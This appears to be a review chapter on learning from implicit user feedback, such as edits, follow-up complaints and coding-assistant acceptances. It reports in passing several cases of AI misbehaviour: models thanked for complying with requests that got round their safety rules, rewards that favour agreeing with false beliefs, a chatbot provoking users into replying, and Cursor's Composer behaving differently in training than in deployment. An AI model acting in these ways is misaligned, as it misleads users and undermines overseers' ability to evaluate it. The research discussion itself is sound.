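Misra and colleagues derived bounds on how far each method's policy can end up from the ideal one. Their analysis of supervised fine-tuning and DPO assumes that users tend to edit in the right direction. If $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is the probability that a user turns draft $y$ into $y'$, and $\pi_*$ is the ideal policy, then

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_*(y \mid x)}.$$

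If the ideal policy is four times as likely to write the 60-day letter as the 30-day letter, users are four times as likely to change a given 30-day letter into the 60-day one as to do the reverse. Given this assumption, pairs of drafts and edits follow the Bradley-Terry model, which justifies using DPO on them. The ideal policy here is only the one that keeps expected edits low while staying near the reference model, so an error that users never notice doesn't count against it.

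The bound for supervised fine-tuning includes an error that more data can't remove. Let $\gamma$ be the lowest probability, across all drafts, that users edit a draft into the ideal response. Even with unlimited data, the trained policy may keep up to a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the original model's distance from the ideal. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, up to 80% of the distance can remain, because the policy imitates texts that users only partly fixed. Supervised fine-tuning is therefore the best choice when users usually edit drafts into the ideal response, or when the original model was already close to the ideal.

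DPO's error bound has no such floor and approaches zero as the number of pairs grows. The number of pairs needed depends on how well the log covers the kinds of output that training has to compare, so DPO is the better choice when coverage is good and users make only partial edits.

The bound for the cost-based method doesn't depend on how users edit. It supports using this method when the other two do badly, as long as the deployed model already gives the best responses a reasonable probability and the cost follows a simple pattern, such as a weighted sum of a few features. All three results are upper bounds, so they suggest which signal will do best but don't prove it.

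Since a company can't know in advance which case applies, Misra and colleagues combined the signals in two ways. Early ensembling trains one policy on the DPO loss plus $\lambda$ times the supervised loss, where $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Late ensembling, their main proposal, trains several policies separately and chooses among them while real requests come in. In round $t$ it uses the policy with the lowest value of

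$$\frac{C(\pi)}{N(\pi)} - \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(\pi)}},$$

where $C(\pi)$ is the total edit cost of that policy's answers so far and $N(\pi)$ is the number of times it has answered. The first term is the average cost. The second favours policies with few trials, in case their early results were unlucky.

They tested these methods on summarising documents and writing emails. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote the drafts, and a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, played a user whose hidden preferences depended on the type of document, such as bullet points for one and a casual tone for another. The training logs held 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails, with separate versions for "strong" users, who applied all their preferences, and "weak" users, who applied a random few each time. They then tested every policy on 200 requests from a strong user. The table gives the average edit distance per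 word of the response, so lower is better. The last column gives each method's largest gap from the best method in any of the four settings.

| Method | Summaries, strong users | Summaries, weak users | Emails, strong users | Emails, weak users | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Supervised | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
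| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

The results on summaries fit the theory well. Supervised fine-tuning nearly halved the edits when it learned from strong users but barely reduced them when it learned from weak ones. DPO did better with weak users, but with strong users it did worse than no training. Its policies tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, though the researchers trimmed the repetitions before scoring. Adding the supervised loss to DPO helped a great deal on summaries, possibly because it keeps the edited text from becoming less probable.

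The case for late ensembling is weaker than the paper's emphasis suggests. It did worse than early ensembling in three of the four settings, because it has to use some of its 200 rounds on the poorer policies. Its largest shortfall was 0.159 against 0.161, effectively a tie, and with a different model playing the user the figures were 0.086 and 0.096. Late ensembling is useful mainly as a safeguard, since on emails from weak users early ensembling was hardly better than no training. Misra and colleagues didn't test the cost-based method because it was hard to implement, so they used edit distance only to choose between policies, not to train one.

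### Assuming only that the edit is an improvement

Coactive learning starts from the idea that users seldom produce the best possible answer. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012) introduced it for systems such as search engines, where a user can point to a better result without knowing the best one. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, applied it to edits. If $R$ is the user's own, unobserved measure of quality and $y^*$ is the best possible answer, they assume that

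$$R(x,y') - R(x,y) \ge \alpha\,\big[R(x,y^*) - R(x,y)\big] - \xi.$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves, and $\xi$ allows for edits that fall short or make the draft worse. Suppose the tenant's draft deserves 60 points, the edited letter 80 and a perfect letter 100. The edit then achieves half of the possible improvement, so $\alpha$ is 0.5.

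Tucker and colleagues proved that the average distance between the model's answers and the best ones is at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\big(\bar\xi + \bar\Delta\big),$$

where $\bar\xi$ is the average of the error terms and $\bar\Delta$ is the average loss of the algorithm that learns to rank drafts below their edited versions. Halving the share that each edit achieves doubles the bound, but learning can continue as long as the ranking keeps improving and the errors are small. The proof assumes that the user always sees the answer the model scores highest.

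Their algorithm, CoRLL, approximates this in a loop. For each request, the policy generates one or more drafts, and CoRLL shows the user the one with the highest implied reward, DPO's measure of how much training has raised a text's probability. The user edits the draft, and CoRLL records the edited text as better than the original. After about 64 pairs, it updates the policy with one DPO step. Because the drafts always come from a recent version of the policy, the pairs stay nearly on-policy.

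The main experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and one with 13 billion to act as a helpful assistant. An expert model played the user. CoRLL improved even when the expert rewrote only the last five tokens of a summary. In another test, the expert wrote several new responses to each request, and the simulator returned the one that was the smallest improvement on the draft. GPT-4 preferred summaries from the model trained this way with CoRLL to the untrained model's 67% of the time, compared with 56% after conventional training on pairs of the model's own answers. For the assistant, the figures were 59% and 54%. Some of the advantage must come from the expert, which supplied better text than the small model could, but a knowledgeable user would also supply better text.

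CoRLL was also robust to mistaken edits. By the end of training, the "improved" text was worse than the draft in over 35% of summaries and over 45% of assistant answers, yet the win rates barely changed. These mistakes were probably mild, because the simulator returned its best attempt whenever it couldn't beat the draft. The bound depends on the size of the errors as well as their number. A user who replaces a correct medicine dose with a dangerous one makes a much larger error than the simulator did.

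### Writing the preference down

A company can also learn from edits without changing the model's weights. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 describe what each user seemed to want. Their algorithm, CIPHER, finds the earlier requests most similar to the new one, usually one or five of them, and merges the descriptions stored with them. It adds the result to the prompt, which the model uses to write its draft. If the user makes more than a minimal edit, GPT-4 writes a new description to explain the change. After the tenant's edit, CIPHER might store "formal letters, no apologies" for use with the next letter to a landlord.

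The user can read such a description and correct it, which is impossible with a change spread over billions of parameters. Using a description also avoids the expense of fine-tuning a model for every user, and the company doesn't have to repeat its safety tests.

GPT-4 also played the user in the experiments, with a fixed set of hidden preferences for each type of document. Over 200 requests, the best versions of CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. The user still edited between four and five times as much as when the model knew the true preferences. CIPHER learned some preferences quickly, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles, and others only later, such as a question-and-answer format for movie reviews. The only test with people was small. Its three participants made about twice as many changes to CIPHER's summaries as to those written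 with the true preferences.

### What real users put into their edits

Real users often know things the model doesn't, unlike simulated users, which have fixed preferences and no information beyond the prompt. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,000 patient visits recorded by a product that drafts clinical notes from conversations. They estimate that over 45% of the notes clinicians edited contain at least one addition or change the model's input doesn't support. The clinician may have examined the patient in silence or seen a test result that arrived later.

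Training on such an edit teaches the model to guess. If the tenant hadn't attached the lease, "60 days" would still be the right correction, but a model trained on it would learn to state a notice period it couldn't know. Jeong and colleagues tested the effect on a partly artificial dataset, because real clinical edits are private. Three small models wrote summaries of 5,821 hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited these towards the clinicians' own versions. After training on the raw edits, all three models covered more of what clinicians had written, but they also invented more. The accuracy score of one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

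When the researchers undid the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients. They judged the model trained on raw edits less faithful to the records than the untrained model in eight cases, and the model trained on filtered edits at least as faithful as the untrained model in nine cases.

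An edit made because the user's plans changed can look like a correction too. If the landlord had phoned to offer an earlier end date, the tenant might have rewritten the letter to accept it, although the draft was right when the model wrote it. Changed requirements accounted for 5% of the interruptions in Anthropic's study of Claude Code, and presumably for some share of edits. A filter for unsupported edits would catch the new date because it isn't in the request, but would miss a change of mind about something the request left open.

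Personal style is harder to separate from quality. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) watched nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, some by editing AI drafts. A main part of the doctors' work was adapting generic answers to local practice and their patients' expectations. These changes improve the answers for that hospital but may make them wrong for another. Jeong and colleagues also tried to remove edits that reflected personal preference, but the model that labelled them agreed with experts on only 13 of 25. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a method that inferred a single preference for all kinds of document increased the editing of summaries by about 20% compared with no learning. A company that averages the edits of millions of users into one model risks the same result.

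Some edits may not improve the text. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes simulated consultations in which an AI system interviewed patients and drafted notes for a supervising doctor. The doctors often edited the notes, but an independent panel found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans. Many of the edits dealt with excessive length, and a shorter note can be easier to read without changing the diagnosis. The edits may still have been useful, but the result fits poorly with the assumption that an edited text is always a better answer.

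Hurried users also miss errors, and the text they leave unchanged then seems approved. Checking helps to some degree. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, cites a fall in the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. It warns that omissions are especially hard to catch, because the reader has to notice what is missing. Sharma and colleagues also saw automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

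*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) points to the same problem in drafted replies to patients. An automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft in the drafts clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded, so clinicians tended to reject drafts with more errors. But a few subtle errors were more common in the used drafts. For example, failures to tell the patient to seek urgent care were 1.1 percentage points more frequent. With only 132 used drafts, that difference amounts to one or two messages, too few to establish a pattern.

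A missed error affects the three signals differently. Suppose the tenant's draft also gave the wrong flat number in its first line, and the tenant didn't notice. Supervised fine-tuning would make the wrong number part of the target. A preference pair would contain it in both versions, so it would cancel out and DPO would neither reward nor correct it. The edit distance would still be 11, the same as if the number were right.

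## Corrections in the user's next message

Many users respond to a bad answer by typing what is wrong with it, rather than editing it or pressing a button. If the tenant had replied "No, the lease says 60 days", that message would have contained both the correction and the reason for it. Such messages are mixed in with new questions, thanks and changes of plan, so a company first has to find the corrections and then convert them into a form that a training loss can use.

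### Finding corrections in a log

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sorted users' replies into five categories. One author read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 models, and excluded those that were offensive or not in English. The remaining 223 contained 101 pieces of feedback.

| Category | What the tenant might have written | Cases |
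|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "I need a letter that ends my lease" | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure about the 30 days?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, the lease says 60 days" | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Praises the answer | "Great, thanks" | 9 |

About a third of the conversations contained some feedback, and very little of it was praise.

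A million conversations were too many to read by hand, so the researchers prompted an open model, Mixtral, to find and label the feedback. In the hand-labelled conversations, it flagged 134 passages, of which only 58 matched the human labels. Many of the others were debatable, such as a follow-up question that may have implied that the first answer was incomplete. On the full collection, Mixtral extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback, with about 15 negative ones for every positive one.

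Estimates of how common feedback is vary widely. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 34 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI's models. They found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages, and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify messages from all of WildChat. It labelled 40.4% of all user messages as new requests, 26.5% as further attempts with feedback, and 1.25% as praise. Only about 36% of follow-ups were attempts with feedback, but the share rose to 83% after the fifth turn.

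The sample of 34 conversations is small, but differing definitions probably explain much of the gap. "Could you label the y-axis?" can be a complaint about a chart or a request for the next step. Baumann and colleagues used a narrower definition to measure how often developers pushed back in writing, which covers corrections, rejections and reports of failure.

Automatic detection was also poor. Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with worked examples. In the fully labelled conversations, 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback. Newer models should do better, but people also disagree about these labels.

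Praise is a risky signal even when a detector finds it. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When Liu and colleagues read them, they found people thanking models for complying with requests the models should have refused. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get round a model's safety rules. A company that rewarded every "great job" would reward some successful attempts to do this. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) tells its scoring model to treat thanks for effort as unclear.

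### Training on the verdict or on the words

A company can use a user's complaint only to label the answer as bad, or it can also use what the complaint says. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches. To train on the labels alone, they used KTO, a method that needs only single outputs labelled good or bad. To use the complaint's content, they gave GPT-4o-mini the original answer and the complaint, had it write a new answer, then fine-tuned two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on these answers.

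Training on GPT-4o-mini's answers would help these models even if the complaints were useless. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4o-mini answer the same requests without seeing the complaints, and answer randomly chosen requests. The table gives the scores after training on WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions, while WildBench uses real requests about five times as long. GPT-4 graded both.

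| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Good and bad marks only (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

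Using the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench but much worse results on WildBench, where Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. Using the marks alone helped Vicuna little and also lowered its WildBench score. With LMSYS data, using the complaints again helped Vicuna on MT-Bench but gave Mistral no advantage there, and it hurt both models on WildBench.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows the requests less closely. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives an example of how this could happen. A user asks for a pasta recipe, gets one, and then says it should be vegan. Fine-tuning on the original request and the revised recipe teaches the model to give vegan recipes to people who didn't ask for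 them. The researchers used a model to check real feedback for this problem, and it classified only 47.9% of cases as feedback that should apply to everyone who makes the same request.

They nevertheless dispute the conclusion that the feedback is of little use, and blame the AI judges for it. In their experiment, models revised flawed answers from real conversations with and without the user's feedback. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the complaint in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, and the smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 53% and 26%. In cases where only the revision written with feedback fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. This may be because the judge tended to favour changes of style over corrections of substance, as it did in their analysis of artificially corrupted answers.

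This is a good reason to distrust AI judges, but it doesn't settle the argument. On the real conversations, the automatic check for whether a complaint had been resolved agreed only weakly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The experiment also involved no training. Finally, bias in the judge doesn't easily explain why the same fine-tuning raised scores on MT-Bench and lowered them on WildBench, since GPT-4 graded both.

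Jin and colleagues used the text of each complaint but limited how widely it influenced the model. They paired the answer that drew the complaint with a rewrite that addressed it, and trained on the pairs with DPO. Each pair included a short description of the user's tastes, drawn from their earlier conversations, so the model could associate a vegan recipe with a vegan user. They also discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, and found that this filtering was essential. They had no real conversations about mathematics, so they simulated users who said which step looked wrong without giving the right answer. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

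### Rescoring an answer in hindsight

Rewriting requires a second answer, and whoever writes it may change things the user never mentioned. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) avoid this by having the model rescore the original answer. They call the method self-distillation because the model is its own teacher.

It needs three pieces of text, the conversation so far ($x$), the answer ($y$) and the user's next message ($o$). The model first computes the probability of each token of the answer in the ordinary way. The researchers then add the next message to the prompt, with a note describing it as a future message that should guide the answer. The model goes through the same answer again, without writing anything new, and computes the probabilities a second time. For token $y_i$, let $p_i = \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$ be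 the first probability and $q_i = \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})$ the second. The learning signal is the difference between their logarithms:

$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i.$$

A positive $A_i$ means that the token looks better in the light of the user's message, and a negative one means that it looks worse. The policy gradient then uses $A_i$ in place of the single number $\Psi$ that would otherwise apply to the whole output:

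$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha \sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log p_i.$$

In the researchers' example, a user writes, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model replies, "YES, water is wet," and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | $A_i$ |
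|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.13 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |

Training makes "YES" slightly more likely and the comma much less likely, so the model will more often stop after the first word. The penalty on "water" is small because some word has to follow the comma. A single penalty on the whole answer would also have made "YES" less likely, although the user didn't object to it.

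The note in the prompt matters because the training signal is correct only if the model treats the user's message as guidance for a better answer. If the model treated the complaint purely as evidence, it would infer that the answer had probably broken the instruction, since people seldom write "I said YES or NO only" after a one-word reply. It would then give the comma a higher probability, and training would reinforce the mistake.

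Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. The conversations yielded about 50,000 follow-ups. Qwen3-8B improved slightly on all the main benchmarks. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to open-ended requests, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but dropped from 9.0 to 7.8 on a set of hard mathematics and coding questions.

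Older OpenAI models wrote the answers in these logs, so the data were off-policy. Ordinary fine-tuning on those answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains don't come from copying them.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on a random sample of WildChat. It still improved on AlpacaEval and IFEval, though by less, and lost 0.6 points on the hard questions. Part of the reason may be that unrelated messages have little effect. When a user asked for an email to a colleague and then wrote "What is 27*4?", the second message barely changed the probabilities of the email's tokens, so $A_i$ stayed close to zero.

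Self-distillation also has an advantage over a reward for the absence of interventions, because it computes nothing when the user leaves without writing and so does not reward mistakes that the user never notices. It does not penalize them either, and it has no separate check on whether a complaint is justified. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards misleading or unsafe answers through repeated follow-ups.

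### Corrections, refinements and personal taste

A single message can combine several kinds of feedback. The tenant might have written, "The lease says 60 days, make it friendlier, and write to the electricity company too." Self-distillation puts the whole message into the prompt, so both the corrected notice period and the request for a friendlier tone would affect the letters the model writes by default.

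*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SLIFT, a system that has the model split such messages into separate points before training and compare each point with the original request. The model labels a point Fix if every fully valid answer would have to satisfy it, Spec if it selects some valid answers over others, and Null if it gives no reliable direction. In the tenant's message, the notice period is Fix because the lease was attached, the friendlier tone is Spec, and the letter to the electricity company is Null.

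SLIFT then trains two small sets of additional weights and leaves the original model unchanged. The first set, the Generalist, learns from the Fix points through self-distillation. The second, the Specialist, takes each new request and the Generalist's draft as input, and outputs either KEEP or a description of a refinement that is still missing. If a refinement is missing, the Generalist revises the draft once.

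In real conversations, Qwen3-8B labelled 19.4% of the points as Fix (corrections that should change the model's default behaviour), 42.9% as Spec and 37.7% as Null.

The largest gains came from simulated feedback. On a continual-learning benchmark, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while self-distillation on whole messages reached 49.6. Training on real feedback raised the scores of Ministral, a 14-billion-parameter model, by about 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval. Its win rate on new requests from the same source as the training data rose by only about one point. The gains from real feedback were probably smaller partly because less of it was usable. An AI annotator judged the first feedback on a task fully usable in 97.0% of simulated cases and 50.4% of real ones.

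KEEP examples, which teach the Specialist when to leave a draft alone, were important. Without them in training, Ministral's IFEval score fell from 69.7 to 57.6, below the untrained model's score of about 66. This was presumably because the Specialist began trying to improve answers that already met the instructions.

*UPSHIFT*, by Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), goes further and changes no weights at all. While a model writes a reply, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, that represent the text. In each past conversation $s$, UPSHIFT subtracts the average hidden state of the first reply, $h_{s,0}$, from that of the final reply, $h_{s,T}$, which the model wrote after the user's follow-ups. Averaging over a user's $S$ conversations gives a direction $v_u$, and UPSHIFT adds a small multiple of it to the hidden states $z$ when the user asks something new:

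$$v_u = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(h_{s,T} - h_{s,0}\big), \qquad \tilde z = z + \alpha\, v_u.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Corrections specific to one letter or recipe should largely cancel out in the average, leaving what the user asks for repeatedly, such as shorter answers. The direction affects only that user, and the company can remove it at any time.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 40 simulated users, each with 60 past conversations, and had an AI judge compare the answers on new topics. The best setting raised Qwen3-8B's Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses, as in chess) from 1364 to 1605, a gap that corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons.

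Much of this gain may not be specific to the individual user. In a smaller test with five users, a user's own direction beat directions from other people by only 32 to 72 points on the same model. Many users may ask for similar changes, and a shared direction would then capture most of the benefit. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some users prefer flattery or unwarranted confidence, and the average would preserve those preferences just as it would preserve a preference for short answers.

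### What BlenderBot's replies rewarded

Before models could reliably interpret complaints, researchers used simpler features of the next message. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) worked with 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot. They trained classifiers to predict whether the user would answer, write a long message or sound joyful. They then used a classifier to pick one of 20 candidate replies from BlenderBot, much as Chai used reward models to pick one of four.

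Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's usual ones, and a language model checked them for unwanted traits.

| What the classifier predicted | Preferred new / usual reply | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replies | 32.0% / 33.0% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | 43.0% / 31.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 5 words and sounds joyful | 36.5% / 27.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

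Selecting responses that were likely to get any reply from the user brought no improvement and made BlenderBot more controversial and less friendly. Pang and colleagues suspect that it was provoking people into answering. This is the closest available evidence on what Chai's continuation label may have encouraged, although it comes from a different chatbot. Selecting for long user messages produced the responses that crowdworkers liked best, but it also made unfriendly responses more common, since an angry user can write at length.

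The label for joyful messages looks best in the table, and it halved the share of controversial replies. But Pang and colleagues point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects. An assistant that has to tell people they are wrong would face a similar problem.

### When the user objects to a correct answer

Training on complaints assumes that people complain mainly because an answer is bad. Huang (2026) tests this assumption most directly in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* Huang collected about 1,800 WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly disputed or endorsed something the user believed. One AI judge decided whether the assistant was right, and another decided whether the user's next message was pushback.

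| | Assistant was right | Assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant disputed the user's view | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Assistant endorsed the user's view | 7.2% | 12.2% |

The figures are the share of replying users who pushed back. That share rose by about five percentage points when the model was wrong and by about twelve when it disagreed with the user. If a company scored pushback as −1 and everything else as 0, a correct objection would earn −0.193 on average and agreement with a false belief −0.122, so the reward would favour the false agreement.

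These comparisons are observational, and conversations in which the assistant disagrees may differ in other ways. The correctness labels are also uncertain. When a different model judged correctness in 150 of the disputes, users pushed back after 14% of correct objections and 27% of mistaken ones, so they responded to errors more than the table suggests. Even by these figures, users pushed back about as often when the assistant correctly disputed a belief as when it endorsed a false one.

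Self-distillation offers some protection against unjustified objections. If the model still gives its original answer a high probability when the objection is in its context, $A_i$ stays near zero and training changes little. If the objection makes that answer much less likely, training lowers the probability of a correct answer. Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose slightly after self-distillation, from 62.5 to 63.3, which suggests that unjustified complaints did no broad damage. But MMLU-Pro doesn't test how the model responds when a user disputes its answer.

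Simulated users can hide people's tendency to push back when an assistant disagrees with them. Huang had a GPT-based simulator write the next message in the same conversations, and it pushed back in 27.1% of cases whether the assistant had disputed or endorsed the user's view. It reacted to errors instead. When the assistant disputed a view, the simulator pushed back 21% of the time if the assistant was right and 49% if it was wrong. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude responded to disagreement more as people do, but they all pushed back too often. The strongest results for SLIFT and all the user tests of UPSHIFT relied on simulated users, so those gains may shrink when the complaints come from people who dislike being contradicted.

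## Live training loops in coding assistants

Simulated users don't respond to errors and disagreement as real people do, so a model trained on their reactions can learn the wrong lesson. The code editor company Cursor has tried to avoid this problem by training on its customers' behavior, updating a model several times a day based on what developers did with the previous version. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described how this works for Cursor's coding agent, Composer, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026). They argue that a developer's computer is much easier to simulate than the developer who supervises the agent.

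Federico Cassano of Cursor explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated computer from a real one, and that it behaves differently in training than in the product.

### One cycle of training

Suppose a developer asks Cursor's Composer model to add a date filter to a sales report, and Composer changes two files. The developer keeps the first change, undoes the second and types, "That broke the totals." The editor records these reactions, and Cursor's servers turn them into rewards, presumably positive for the change the developer kept and negative for the one they undid. Cursor collects billions of tokens of such interactions with the current checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights.

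Cursor then runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check whether the update has damaged some other ability. If there is no significant decline, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts collecting user reactions to it. The cycle takes about five hours. A single developer has very little influence on the result, because the signal is noisy and each update needs a large batch of interactions.

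Cursor updates its model this quickly to keep the training data on-policy. Right after each update, the log contains only outputs from the previous policy, and training on these can push the new policy in the wrong direction.

For example, a model might keep adding a comment at the top of new files, which developers nearly always delete. One update could make the comment rare. If Cursor kept training on the old log, the same deletions would keep pushing the model away from comments, including ones that developers would have wanted. Jackson and colleagues warn that off-policy training makes this overshooting more likely. PPO's clipping limits how far the model moves, but Cursor has to deploy the new model to learn how developers react to its outputs.

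### Cursor Tab and the 25% threshold

Cursor first used a live loop for Tab, a model that predicts a developer's next edit. Tab runs whenever the developer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. The developer can accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Tab often doesn't have enough information to predict what the developer will do, and a wrong guess is distracting, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing.

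*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) compares two ways to reduce the number of suggestions that developers reject: filtering Tab's suggestions and training Tab itself. A filter estimates whether the developer will accept a suggestion. GitHub Copilot's 2022 filter used 11 features, including the programming language and the developer's response to the previous suggestion, and blocked any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor chose to train Tab with the policy gradient because a filter can hide a bad suggestion but can't replace it with a better one.

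In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the developer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

If a suggestion has a 40% chance of acceptance, showing it has an expected reward of 0.15, compared with 0 for showing nothing. At 10%, the expected reward is −0.15, so showing nothing is better. A policy that maximises this reward makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, without needing a separate model to estimate that chance.

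If an accepted suggestion is rewarded by $a$ and a rejected one is penalized by $b$, the model should show a suggestion when its probability of acceptance $p$ is greater than $b/(a+b)$. With $a = 0.75$, doubling $b$ from 0.25 to 0.5 would raise this threshold from 25% to 40%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also accounts for the suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping to other parts of the code.

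The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If it had as many opportunities to make suggestions, developers accepted about the same number as before, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and developers accepted 300. The new one would make 790 and they would accept about 303, so the number they didn't accept would fall from 700 to about 487.

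Most of this improvement could have come from withholding bad suggestions. Withholding 210 suggestions that nobody would have accepted would alone have raised the model's accept rate by 27%. No model can identify bad suggestions that perfectly, so the remaining suggestions probably also improved or appeared at better moments. A suggestion withheld after one keystroke may have appeared after the next, when the developer's intention was clearer. Cursor doesn't describe how it compared the two models or give margins of error.

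Collecting data on a new Tab checkpoint and preparing the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab receives an average of about 33 million requests in two hours, but the log contains no reactions to suggestions the model withheld. If Tab stopped making suggestions in a certain kind of file, it could miss when developers would start accepting them. The policy gradient relies on some randomness in the model's behaviour to keep testing such cases.

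### How to record a rejection

The reward for Cursor's Tab needs a rule for when a developer has rejected a suggestion. Pressing the Tab key means acceptance, but many developers ignore an unwanted suggestion and keep typing. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), from the open reinforcement learning framework RLinf, reproduces Cursor's method with Continue, an open-source coding assistant. The modified Continue plugin records a suggestion as accepted when the developer presses Tab, and as rejected if the developer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds.

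This rule is easy to implement but produces some wrong labels. If a developer types the suggested code by hand, the prediction was right but counts as a rejection. A developer who takes twelve seconds to read a long suggestion also exceeds the limit, so training on these labels would favour suggestions that people can read quickly. The rule also counts a suggestion as accepted if the developer presses Tab and deletes the code a minute later.

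Each suggestion receives only one reaction, so RLinf couldn't use GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same request. It instead used PPO without a critic, the extra model that PPO normally trains to predict rewards. Leaving out the critic makes the updates noisier, and RLinf relies on clipping to keep training stable.

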